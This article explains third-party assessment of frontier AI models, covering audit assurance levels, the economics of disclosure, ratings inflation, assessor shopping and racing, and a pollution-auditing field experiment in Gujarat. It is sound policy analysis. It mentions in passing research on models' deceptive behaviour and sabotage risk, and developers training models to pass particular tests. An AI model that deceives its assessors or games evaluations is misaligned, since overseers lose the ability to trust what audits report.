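# Third-party assessment of frontier AI models and its effect on safety practice

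## What third-party assessment is and what is claimed for it

Third-party assessment of frontier AI is the examination of frontier models, and of the companies that build them, by people independent of those companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers. Developers test their own models for dangerous abilities before release and publish some of the results, usually in a document called a system card. Outside assessors repeat, extend or question that work.

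Advocates of third-party assessment claim that assessors supply evidence about risk that developers cannot or will not supply themselves. They also make the more ambitious claim that assessment changes how developers compete. In their view, once outsiders can see which developers are careful, each developer gains by being visibly safer than its rivals, and practice improves across the industry. This is usually called a "race to the top".

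*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessment has consisted of testing a model before release through an API, the interface that customers' software uses to query the model. Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to invite outside assessors. In its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about them, Anthropic promises external tests "as appropriate"; OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible" in its own framework. Rules in the European Union and Illinois have begun to limit that discretion. In 2026, a few assessors also started to work inside developers' offices.

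### Who assesses whom

A developer might claim that its new model will not help a novice make a pathogen. If the developer's own biologists test the model, the assessment is first-party. If the developer hires a firm to write harder questions or supply extra staff, the assessment is second-party. It is third-party if a body with no such tie to the developer chooses what to test and draws its own conclusions.

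The industry uses "third-party" more loosely. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives outside assessors three functions: confirming the developer's tests, testing the same claim by other methods, and supplementing the developer's staff where it lacks expertise or people. The last of these is second-party assessment, so a system card that credits outside testers may describe either second-party or third-party work.

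Assessors also vary in how independent they are of developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a survey of the field and a proposal for its future, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that assessors depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, typically under confidential contracts. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), risk-management standards call for independent review in general terms but don't explain how to secure it.

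Governments run some of the largest teams. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research both began as nonprofits. METR is known for measuring how far models can act on their own, and Apollo for looking for deceptive behaviour. Commercial firms also sell specialist testing. One of them, Irregular, examined the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5. Academics and independent researchers are the most numerous group, but they mostly work with the same access as any customer, often without legal protection.

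### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the general term and divide assessments by purpose. An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model or an organisation. For the pathogen claim, that property is how much the model helps, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several ways to measure it. In automated tests, the model answers sets of questions and a second model grades the answers against expert-written rubrics. These tests are quick and broad, but they do not resemble real use, and the institute warns against basing strong claims on them alone. In expert red teaming, a specialist spends time trying to get dangerous help from the model, usually trying each scenario only once. A human uplift study tests the claim most directly, because it compares people who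 have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they must choose a harmless substitute task and give reasons to think that success at it predicts success at the real one.

In verification, an assessor checks whether a developer's claim is true. Suppose the developer reports in its system card that novices with the model did no better than novices with a search engine. The assessor can rerun the study's tests with the same prompts and scoring. It can also examine the study's design. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test on pathogens that may measure the ability to create a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Finally, the assessor can trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. A rerun will expose a scoring error that a design review can miss, but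 it won't reveal that a test was badly chosen.

An audit joins verification to evaluation, sets both against a stated standard, and draws on non-public information. The standard may be a law, an industry norm or the developer's own safety framework. Auditors of the pathogen claim would want to know whether the developer ran the tests that its framework requires, and whether anyone overrode the result. They would also look beyond the tested model, because of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error: an accurate finding about a part that leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Their four varieties of the error all apply here:

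- The developer may keep another version of the model, for internal use or for a single customer, that lacks the filters.
- It may loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool a week after the test.
- A model that refuses a request in conversation may comply when a software agent breaks the request into small steps.
- A thief may copy the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and run it with no safeguards at all.

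Certification is a public statement that something meets a stated standard. The International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021) defines it as "third-party attestation", following the international standard ISO/IEC 17000. A company that vouches for itself makes a "declaration" instead. According to the standard's notes, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, an attestation conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

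An assessor would need an agreed limit on how much help is too much, and an agreed way to measure it, to certify the pathogen claim. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that technical standards for such tests do not exist. The AI Security Institute had earlier judged the science "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe, and in April 2026 *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still found little consensus on protocols, scope or disclosure. An assessor could, however, certify today that a developer followed its own framework, though the value of that certificate depends entirely on how demanding the framework is.

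### How much an audit can establish

Two audits of the same developer may deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much the auditor checks directly rather than accepting on the developer's word.

| Level | What the assessor sees | What it must take on trust | What it can conclude | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
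|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents. Weeks to a few months. | Most of what the developer states about its training, its practices and its other systems | Standard tests turned up no dangerous ability, and documents show no glaring gap from policy, for this system | Achievable; early pilots done |
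| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Some model internals; samples of training logs; internal safety documents; records of decisions; staff from several departments. Months at least. | That the sampled areas are representative and the developer is not actively deceiving it | The developer's tests hold up, the release followed its rules, and the tested model is the deployed one | Expected early to mid-2026 |
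| AAL-3, high assurance | All models, training data, computing records and safety-related communications, with authority to examine anything. Several years. | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No large undisclosed training run took place; most concealment would have come to light | Uncertain; early 2027 at best |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, samples of hardware and short-notice inspections | That no unknown evasion technique or flaw in well-studied cryptography exists | The developer complies even if it has been trying to cheat | Infeasible; late 2027 at best |

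On the pathogen claim, an AAL-1 auditor could write that weeks of testing found no evidence that the model helps novices. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the developer's uplift study holds up under review and that the public is using the same model the developer tested. Neither auditor could rule out that the developer has an unfiltered copy of the model and chose not to mention it.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, but concede that work at this level would not count as an audit by the standards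 of some other fields. Their expected date for AAL-2 has passed. Charnock and colleagues describe two engagements inside developers, one lasting three weeks and the other six days, whereas AAL-2 requires months. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so the scale comes partly from people with an interest in more auditing, though they state plainly what the lower levels would miss.

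### The California report's argument

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) states both claims briefly. In September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academic and policy leaders to advise the state on governing AI. The resulting report endorses no particular bill and sums up its approach as "trust but verify".

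Bommasani and colleagues argue for third-party assessment on the grounds that developers can publish only what they know, and cannot on their own fully understand a technology this new and this quick to spread. In their account, outsiders add scale, since thousands of people are willing to test models and no internal team is that large. Outsiders also have more diverse backgrounds and disciplines, which helps uncover blind spots, and they are independent, meaning free from commercial and contractual ties to the developer.

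These strengths rarely come together in one assessor. The thousands of willing outsiders are independent, but Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators have only the access of an ordinary user. The few with deeper access got it from the developer. For the pathogen claim, the number of assessors matters less. The Frontier Model Forum sees particular value in outside help on highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may lack both data and expertise. On such subjects, a small government team with security clearance could contribute more than a large crowd.

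Bommasani and colleagues also argue that transparency changes how companies compete. When developers disclose their safety measures and outsiders verify them, they reason, any departure from best practice becomes apparent and may attract scrutiny. This gives companies stronger reasons to adopt best practice, leading to a race to the top that benefits responsible companies and raises standards generally. This is a prediction about how companies will behave and needs its own evidence, but the report cites none, although it cites many sources elsewhere. It also cites nothing a few pages later, when it predicts that the same dynamics will reduce developers' exposure to litigation.

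### What the comparisons with other industries support

The nearest thing to such evidence in the California report is a set of histories. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Oil companies did much the same with climate change. ExxonMobil researchers projected warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Both are good evidence that a company may know of a danger and hide it, which is a reason not to rely on first-party assessment.

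These cases are much weaker evidence that outside assessment would have changed the companies' conduct. Bommasani and colleagues say only that third-party assessment "could have" realigned incentives in the energy industry, and they chose their cases by looking for moments when regulation could have made a difference. The tobacco case suggests the opposite. Independent researchers published strong evidence on lung cancer in the 1950s, and the industry responded with a campaign of doubt. According to the report, only litigation, which ended in a settlement in 1998, forced the companies to disclose what they knew. In the oil case, a contractor told the industry about the danger directly. The Stanford Research Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures in a 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, which was still playing down the risk in 1980.

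The report's success stories are pesticides, building codes and seat belts, all cases of government regulation. Regulators evaluate pesticides and fine people who misuse them, and building codes bind every builder. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959. Any buyer could see the improvement, yet Bommasani and colleagues credit a 1968 federal mandate, which the car industry had opposed, with putting it in every new American car. These examples support the view that rules can make products safer without ruining an industry, but they don't show whether published assessments make products safer through competition.

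### From a race to the bottom to a race to the top

The race to the bottom that advocates hope to replace involves the same companies and the same rivalry. Safety work takes time and money and brings no return, so each developer is under pressure to do less of it than it would if its rivals were not advancing. Brundage and colleagues describe how safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also point to adverse selection, in which buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, so the careless one can make the same claims at lower cost. An audit would let the careful developer prove the difference and be rewarded with government contracts, cheaper insurance or a stronger position in court. Formal models of incentives specify more exactly when that works.

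The pathogen example shows a weakness in relying on customers to press developers for safety. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car, but a company that buys an AI coding assistant gains little by choosing the developer with the better biological safeguards, because it is no more likely than anyone else to fall victim to a pathogen. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point when they note that individuals can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. For the gravest risks, the pressure on developers would therefore probably have to come from regulators, courts or insurers.

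The race-to-the-top claim depends on four steps: assessors find problems, the findings become known, someone who matters to the developer reacts, and the developer responds by becoming safer.

*Assessors find problems.* The best evidence for this claim is a fault that outsiders found and the developer's own tests missed, such as a way for novices to get help with laboratory work that the filters should have blocked. If outsiders only reproduce what the developer already knew, they add credibility but no new evidence about risk. A clean result is hard to interpret because it could come from a safe model or a weak test.

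*The findings become known.* The evidence for this step would be published reports that name the assessor, explain the method and include the unwelcome results. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often omit the method and sometimes do not name the assessor. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen would help someone to make one. This step can still work if the assessor publishes its conclusion and a regulator or insurer sees the rest, but not if the developer can remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing.

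*Someone with influence over the developer reacts.* Customers might leave, an insurer might raise its premium, a regulator might open a case, or valued employees might resign. This step fails if developers with poor results keep winning the same contracts and investment as developers with good ones. Press coverage is weak evidence that this step has occurred unless it leads to one of these reactions.

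*The developer responds by becoming safer.* It might repair the fault, test more thoroughly next time or delay a release. But it has easier options: it can train the model to pass one particular test, make vaguer claims, restrict access, or go to a more lenient assessor (assessor shopping). Even if one developer does improve, a race also requires its rivals to improve for fear of comparing badly.

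Assessment can improve safety without publicity or outside pressure. If an assessor privately tells a developer about a fault and the developer fixes it before release, that model is safer, but rival developers learn nothing from the episode and have no new reason to change. Even a general improvement in safety practice would not prove that developers were competing on safety, because they might have been responding to a new law or to alarm at what their own models could do. The most useful evidence compares companies or periods that differ in how much outside assessment they faced and in little else.

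## What economic theory predicts

Economists have studied adverse selection since 1970, mostly in markets for used cars, bonds and other goods whose quality sellers know better than buyers. Their models give fairly exact conditions under which an outside check makes higher quality profitable. Economists have also described several ways in which assessors and sellers can both profit from a check that improves nothing.

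### Why unverifiable claims drive out safety

George Akerlof set out the basic problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Owners of used cars know whether their cars are sound, but buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects average quality. That price is too low for owners of sound cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

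Developers can also choose how good their product is, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that safety work costs a developer 10 per model, and that buyers would pay a premium of 30 for a model they knew to be safe. Half of developers do the work, but all developers claim to. Buyers can't tell who is honest, so they pay everyone half of 30, or 15. A safe developer keeps 5 after costs and an unsafe one keeps 15, so any safe developer can raise its profit by dropping the work. Once only a quarter of developers are safe, the premium falls to 7.5 and safe developers lose money. Eventually no developer does the work and the premium disappears, even though buyers valued safety at three times its cost.

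In many markets, buyers learn about a product's quality by using it. A company soon notices if its AI coding assistant deletes files, and it can switch to another. But daily use will not reveal whether the same model would help a novice make a pathogen, because almost no customer ever asks it to. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. A frontier model is a credence good with respect to its gravest risks, so customers' experience is a poor substitute for an outside check.

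### Why silence should count against a developer

The prediction changes if a developer can prove its claims. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who may hide facts about his product but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume that anything he hides is unfavourable, so he discloses everything, a result economists call unravelling. Milgrom credits Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, with essentially the same argument.

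In a simple model, each developer has a verifiable safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every developer kept its score secret, buyers would assume that each scored 50, the average. Every developer above 50 would therefore publish. Buyers would then assume that the rest scored 25, the average of those between 0 and 50. Developers above 25 would publish in turn, which would lower the estimate for the rest to 12.5. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

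Milgrom's proof is short. Let x be everything the seller knows and r what it reports. The seller could always have reported x in full, so it will choose r only if buyers then think at least as well of the product:

expected quality given r ≥ expected quality given x

Buyers who understand the seller's motives are right on average, so across all possible cases their estimates of quality have the same average as the estimates the seller's full evidence supports. If the buyers' estimate is also never lower than the one the evidence supports, the two must be equal in every case. No seller can then look better than its evidence warrants, and buyers treat anything withheld as bad news.

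This result holds only if the seller cannot lie, communication costs nothing, and buyers think hard about why a seller would keep quiet. Buyers must also be able to detect that the seller has withheld something, which, as Milgrom acknowledges, amounts to letting them verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Frontier AI is far from meeting this last condition. According to Brundage and colleagues, readers can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Some secrecy is also legitimate, so a developer's silence may have an innocent explanation.

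The unravelling stops if silence can have an innocent explanation. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes prove inconclusive. A seller that learns its product is bad stays silent, and buyers cannot distinguish it from a seller with no result to report. Suppose that half of all developers have only inconclusive results, whatever their true scores. Developers with conclusive scores below about 41 will then stay silent, and buyers will treat every silent developer as if it had scored about 41. A developer that scored 5 benefits greatly, at the expense of developers whose tests really were inconclusive.

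Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the evidence. If the seller has N results and the buyer can take in k of them, there is an equilibrium in which the seller shows the k best. The buyer isn't fooled, because he assumes that every hidden result is no better than the worst one he saw, but he learns less than he would from full disclosure. A developer that runs forty safety tests and puts six in its launch announcement may also be choosing its best results. If an assessor chose the six instead, that would remove the bias toward favorable results without requiring customers to read all forty.

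### Certificates that mark only a minimum

An assessor has its own interests, and even a truthful one may choose to reveal very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied certifiers that learn a seller's quality and decide how much to disclose. He found that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the value created.

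Suppose that product quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and that the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. Buyers offer 50, the average quality, to a seller with a certificate. They offer nothing to a seller without one, because they assume its product is the worst. Even the worst seller will then pay a fee of almost 50, because it would earn nothing without a certificate. The certifier therefore collects nearly all of what buyers pay, even though the certificate gives them no information about quality. If some products do more harm than good, the certifier gains by refusing to certify them, which creates a minimum standard.

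The result is similar when sellers choose the test themselves. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (2019), DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz consider a seller who does not yet know the quality of its own asset and can pay for a test. A developer with a newly trained model is more like this seller than like Milgrom's well-informed salesman. They conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market, and that a social planner could make it more efficient by raising the standard.

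A pass/fail certificate can get careless developers to meet a safety standard, provided that the standard is high enough to require a change. It gives developers who already exceed the standard no reason to go further, since the certificate does not show the extra effort. Developers will keep competing above the standard only if assessors report finer information, such as grades, ranks or detailed findings.

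### Inflated verdicts and shopping for assessors

Unlike the models so far, *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) allows assessors to lie. In its model, a rating agency receives an imperfect signal about whether an investment is good or bad and proposes a rating to the company selling it. The seller sees the rating before deciding whether to pay to have it published. It never pays for a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If the agency lies and the investment fails, investors ignore its ratings from then on.

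The agency therefore inflates when its fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation:

fee > (probability of exposure) × (value of reputation)

An inflated verdict on a frontier AI model may be very unlikely to be exposed. A bad bond defaults within a few years, but a dangerous model might go a long time without anyone using it to make a pathogen. With a fee of $500,000, which is within the estimated range for an AAL-1 audit, and a 1 in 100 chance of exposure, an assessor would lose by inflating its verdict only if its reputation were worth more than $50 million. This calculation ignores conscience and professional pride, which matter in a field with many nonprofits, and it applies only where payment depends on the verdict.

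Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who recognize inflated ratings, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. Inflation becomes more likely as the share of trusting investors grows, and also when the client is large or returns often. Only a few companies train frontier models, so almost every client of a frontier assessor is large and returns often.

Sellers can also exploit honest assessors. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that every agency reports its true opinion. Because assessment is noisy, those opinions differ, and a seller who collects several can publish only the most flattering. Published ratings are therefore too high on average, even though each agency's ratings are unbiased. Sellers gain more from shopping when assessments are noisier. The immature science of testing AI models therefore makes assessor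 shopping more attractive, in addition to making each test less reliable.

Economists disagree about whether more assessors would help. Lizzeri finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Bolton and colleagues find that under a broad range of conditions, two rating agencies serve the market worse than one, despite the extra information, because the second gives the seller another chance at a good rating. The results differ because Lizzeri assumes that certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule, while Bolton and colleagues assume that agencies make no such commitment, some investors take ratings at face value, and sellers can withhold ratings they dislike. Frontier assessment currently looks more like the ratings market, since developers have considerable influence over what assessors publish. Adding more AI assessors, as many advocates want, could therefore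 backfire unless the terms of publication change first.

Two remedies follow from the ratings model. The first is to have the seller pay in advance, whatever the verdict, so that the agency has no reason to inflate its rating. The seller can still shop for a favorable rating, so the rules must also require publication of every rating the seller commissions. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency with a guaranteed fee may stop investing in accurate methods, and they recommend outside oversight of those methods. Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections for AI audits, including standard terms of engagement that prevent shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

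### A worked example

The numbers from the discussion of unverifiable claims can be used to work out how accurate an assessor must be. Safety again costs 10, and half of developers are safe, but that share is now fixed. An assessor tests every developer. Safe developers always pass, and unsafe ones pass with probability f. Buyers pay a premium of 30 times the probability that a passing developer is safe.

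Out of every 100 developers, 50 safe ones and 50f unsafe ones pass. A developer that passed is therefore safe with probability 1/(1+f), and its premium is 30/(1+f). A safe developer collects this premium for certain, and an unsafe one collects it with probability f. The gain from being safe is the difference:

gain = 30/(1+f) − f × 30/(1+f) = 30(1−f)/(1+f)

If the assessor passes one unsafe developer in ten (f = 0.1), the gain is about 24.5, well above the cost of 10. At f = 0.5 the gain is exactly 10, and at f = 0.8 it is only 3.3. A pass at f = 0.8 still raises the probability that a developer is safe from 50 to 56 per cent, so an assessment can inform buyers and yet be too weak to make safety worth paying for.

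Suppose an unsafe developer tries k assessors, each with a probability f = 0.2 of wrongly passing it, and publishes only a pass. If the assessors' errors are independent, all of them catch the developer with probability (1−f)^k, so its chance of getting at least one pass is 1−(1−f)^k. Buyers know that developers do this and adjust the premium.

| Assessors tried | Chance that an unsafe developer gets a pass | Premium for a pass | Gain from being safe | Gain minus cost |
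|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 20.2 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 18.9 | 7.7 | −2.3 |

With four assessors, the gain from safety work no longer covers its cost, even though each assessor is as honest and accurate as before. Buyers' trust in a pass would not solve the problem. If they kept paying 25 for one, the gain would be 10.2, barely above the cost, and they would overpay by about 6 each time.

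The result changes if every developer must go to all four assessors and publish all four verdicts. An unsafe developer then escapes detection only if every assessor errs, which happens about once in 600 cases, and the gain from being safe rises to 29.9. Whether developers may hide a failure therefore determines whether the same four assessors destroy the incentive to be safe or make it almost perfect. Both effects depend on the assessors erring independently. If all four used the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, so developers would gain nothing by shopping among them and the extra verdicts would add no information.

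The example assumes that assessors never fail safe developers, which real assessors sometimes do, and that the share of safe developers is fixed. If a single assessor with f = 0.2 also failed one safe developer in five, the gain would drop from 20 to 14.4. The share of safe developers would also change, and a pass is worth less when few developers are safe. With one assessor at f = 0.2, safety pays only if more than one developer in eight is already safe. With four assessors and selective publication, the threshold rises to about 72 per cent. An industry that starts below the threshold can stay there, because the first developer to improve looks much like the unsafe ones that also passed.

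The calculation's most serious omission is harm to people who are not buyers. Even if an unsafe model also imposed an expected loss of 1,000 on the rest of society, a developer with four assessors to choose from would still do better by skipping safety work that costs 10. If all the harm fell on outsiders, buyers would pay no premium for safety, and developers would gain nothing from it even with a perfect assessor. Liability or a fine could make safety worthwhile for them. In the four-assessor case, an unsafe developer fails all four assessments 41 per cent of the time, so a fine of 6 on any developer without a pass would be just enough to restore the incentive.

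### Effort moves to what assessors measure

The worked example treats a developer as either safe or unsafe, but in practice a developer divides its effort among many kinds of safety work, and assessors measure only some of them. Holmström and Milgrom studied this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Their best-known illustration is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Paying for scores leads the teacher to spend more time on the skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not cover.

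In a simple version of their model, an employee cares only about total effort. Without a bonus, the employee will put in a certain amount and is willing to divide it as the employer wishes. Even a small bonus for the measured task makes an hour there worth more to the employee than an hour on anything else, so the employee puts no effort into the unmeasured task. A larger bonus increases total effort, but all of it still goes to the measured task. The employer may therefore do better with no bonus at all.

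A developer's safety staff face a similar choice. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which outsiders can test through an API, or protect its weights against theft, which outsiders mostly cannot observe. If customers and journalists compare developers on refusals, refusals should improve and security may suffer. The prediction weakens when one kind of work helps the other. Better monitoring of users, for example, might catch both misuse and attempts at theft. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and protect their criteria from gaming, which would make it harder to train for a known test but would not help with risks outside the audit's scope.

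### When developers are racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a contest to build the first transformative AI, with no customers or certificates. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus s. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1−s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1−e, where e stands for enmity.

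When two teams have complete enmity (e = 1), each regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. If both know that one is ahead by 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent risk of disaster. At any higher level, its rival could overtake it and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. At e = 0.5 the rival has less reason to risk disaster, so the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues found that additional teams can also increase the danger.

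"Racing to the Precipice" finds that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own, which is its most awkward result for advocates of assessment. Suppose that two teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average lead is one third and the average risk rises to 67 per cent, because teams in a close race abandon nearly all caution.

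Assessors often publish how capable an AI model is, and according to this economic model, such information may intensify a race. Verified information about safety could instead let rivals agree on precautions and check that everyone keeps to them, but the economic model leaves out such agreements, along with customers, regulators and second chances. It is best read as a warning that an assessor's effect depends on what it measures. A small commercial premium for safety will also have little influence on a developer that believes the first to finish takes everything.

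### Recent models of AI auditing

Economists and computer scientists have begun to model AI auditing directly, though none of the three recent papers described here combines customers, auditors and racing developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) comes closest to the market for frontier models. It considers an AI provider that sells access to firms that build products on its model. Those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to charge higher fees. Competition among the firms generally increases that investment. Audits combined with fines increase it further and need no public money, but they reduce the profits from adopting AI and may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both safety and profits, but taxpayers fund them.

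This prediction is more hopeful than Akerlof's because the buyers themselves suffer when safety is poor. It therefore applies better to risks such as unreliable code or leaked customer data than to risks from pathogens. The results also depend on an "absence-of-disruption" assumption that may fail in fast-moving industries, and frontier AI is among the fastest.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) describes a system for auditing "skills", small add-ons that extend what a language model can do. Auditors vote on whether a skill is malicious, earn a reward for agreeing with the consensus, and lose a deposit for a wrong verdict. Truthful auditing is the only stable strategy if the penalty exceeds the reward and the reward exceeds any bribe. In simulations, auditors who repeatedly voted falsely lost their deposits and reputations, while honest auditors could absorb the losses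 from realistic errors.

Neither half of that condition is easy to meet with frontier developers. A promise of future contracts could work as an unacknowledged bribe worth far more than the fee for one audit. Consensus requires many auditors to examine the same thing, but a frontier developer may admit only one. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient policies for auditing agents who may cheat, but leaves open the cases where the number of agents is finite and where verification is noisy or partial. Both apply to frontier AI, which has few developers and relies on tests that often miss things.

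### Conditions that evidence can test

Together these models predict that assessment will improve safety under the following conditions. Each could turn out to be false in practice.

- Unsafe developers fail much more often than safe ones, counting every attempt. Researchers can check this by planting faults for assessors to find, or by counting the faults that emerge after a clean report. In the worked example, safety stops paying once unsafe developers obtain a pass more than half the time.
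- Developers cannot bury a bad result. A comparison of the assessments that developers commissioned with those that became public would test this, as would the contracts that govern publication.
- An assessor's income does not depend on its verdict. If it does matter who pays, assessors should report more faults when somebody other than the company chooses and pays them, a prediction that a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, put to the test.
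- Silence and poor results cost a developer something, such as customers, contracts, cheaper insurance or staff. If secretive developers do as well as open ones, disclosure will not unravel.
- Assessments distinguish good practice from adequate practice. If developers cluster just above a certificate's threshold and stay there, it has set a floor without starting a race.
- Improvement extends to work that assessors do not measure. Rising scores on published tests alongside stagnant security or internal controls would suggest that effort has merely moved.
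- Somebody makes the developer bear the cost of harm to outsiders. Without liability, regulation or buyers who care about strangers, developers should improve most on faults that annoy customers and least on catastrophic risks.
- The reward for safety exceeds the cost of falling behind. The clearest evidence would be a developer that delays a release because of an assessor's finding while a close rival goes ahead.

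## Evidence from auditing in other industries

The strongest evidence on how assessors' incentives affect their reports comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Researchers changed who chose and paid a group of pollution auditors, then measured what the auditors reported and how much the audited companies polluted. Most other evidence from outside AI is weaker, but it covers influences the experiment left out, such as public grades, customers and insurers.

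### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

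The system's formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

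The regulator agreed to try a different system in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- *Assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
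- *Payment.* A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- *Back-checks.* Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

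Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants audited under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings that auditors reported as just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that back-checkers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
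| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but auditors still reported particle readings just below the limit more than twice as often as back-checkers found them.

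Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. These firms produced better reports when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant, so a lack of skill does not explain the false reports under the old rules.

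### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, and most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Plants could pollute much less and still break the law because many were so far over the limit. For example, the limit for organic waste in water was 30 milligrams per litre, but back-checks found an average of 191 at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would leave the average plant at roughly five times the limit.

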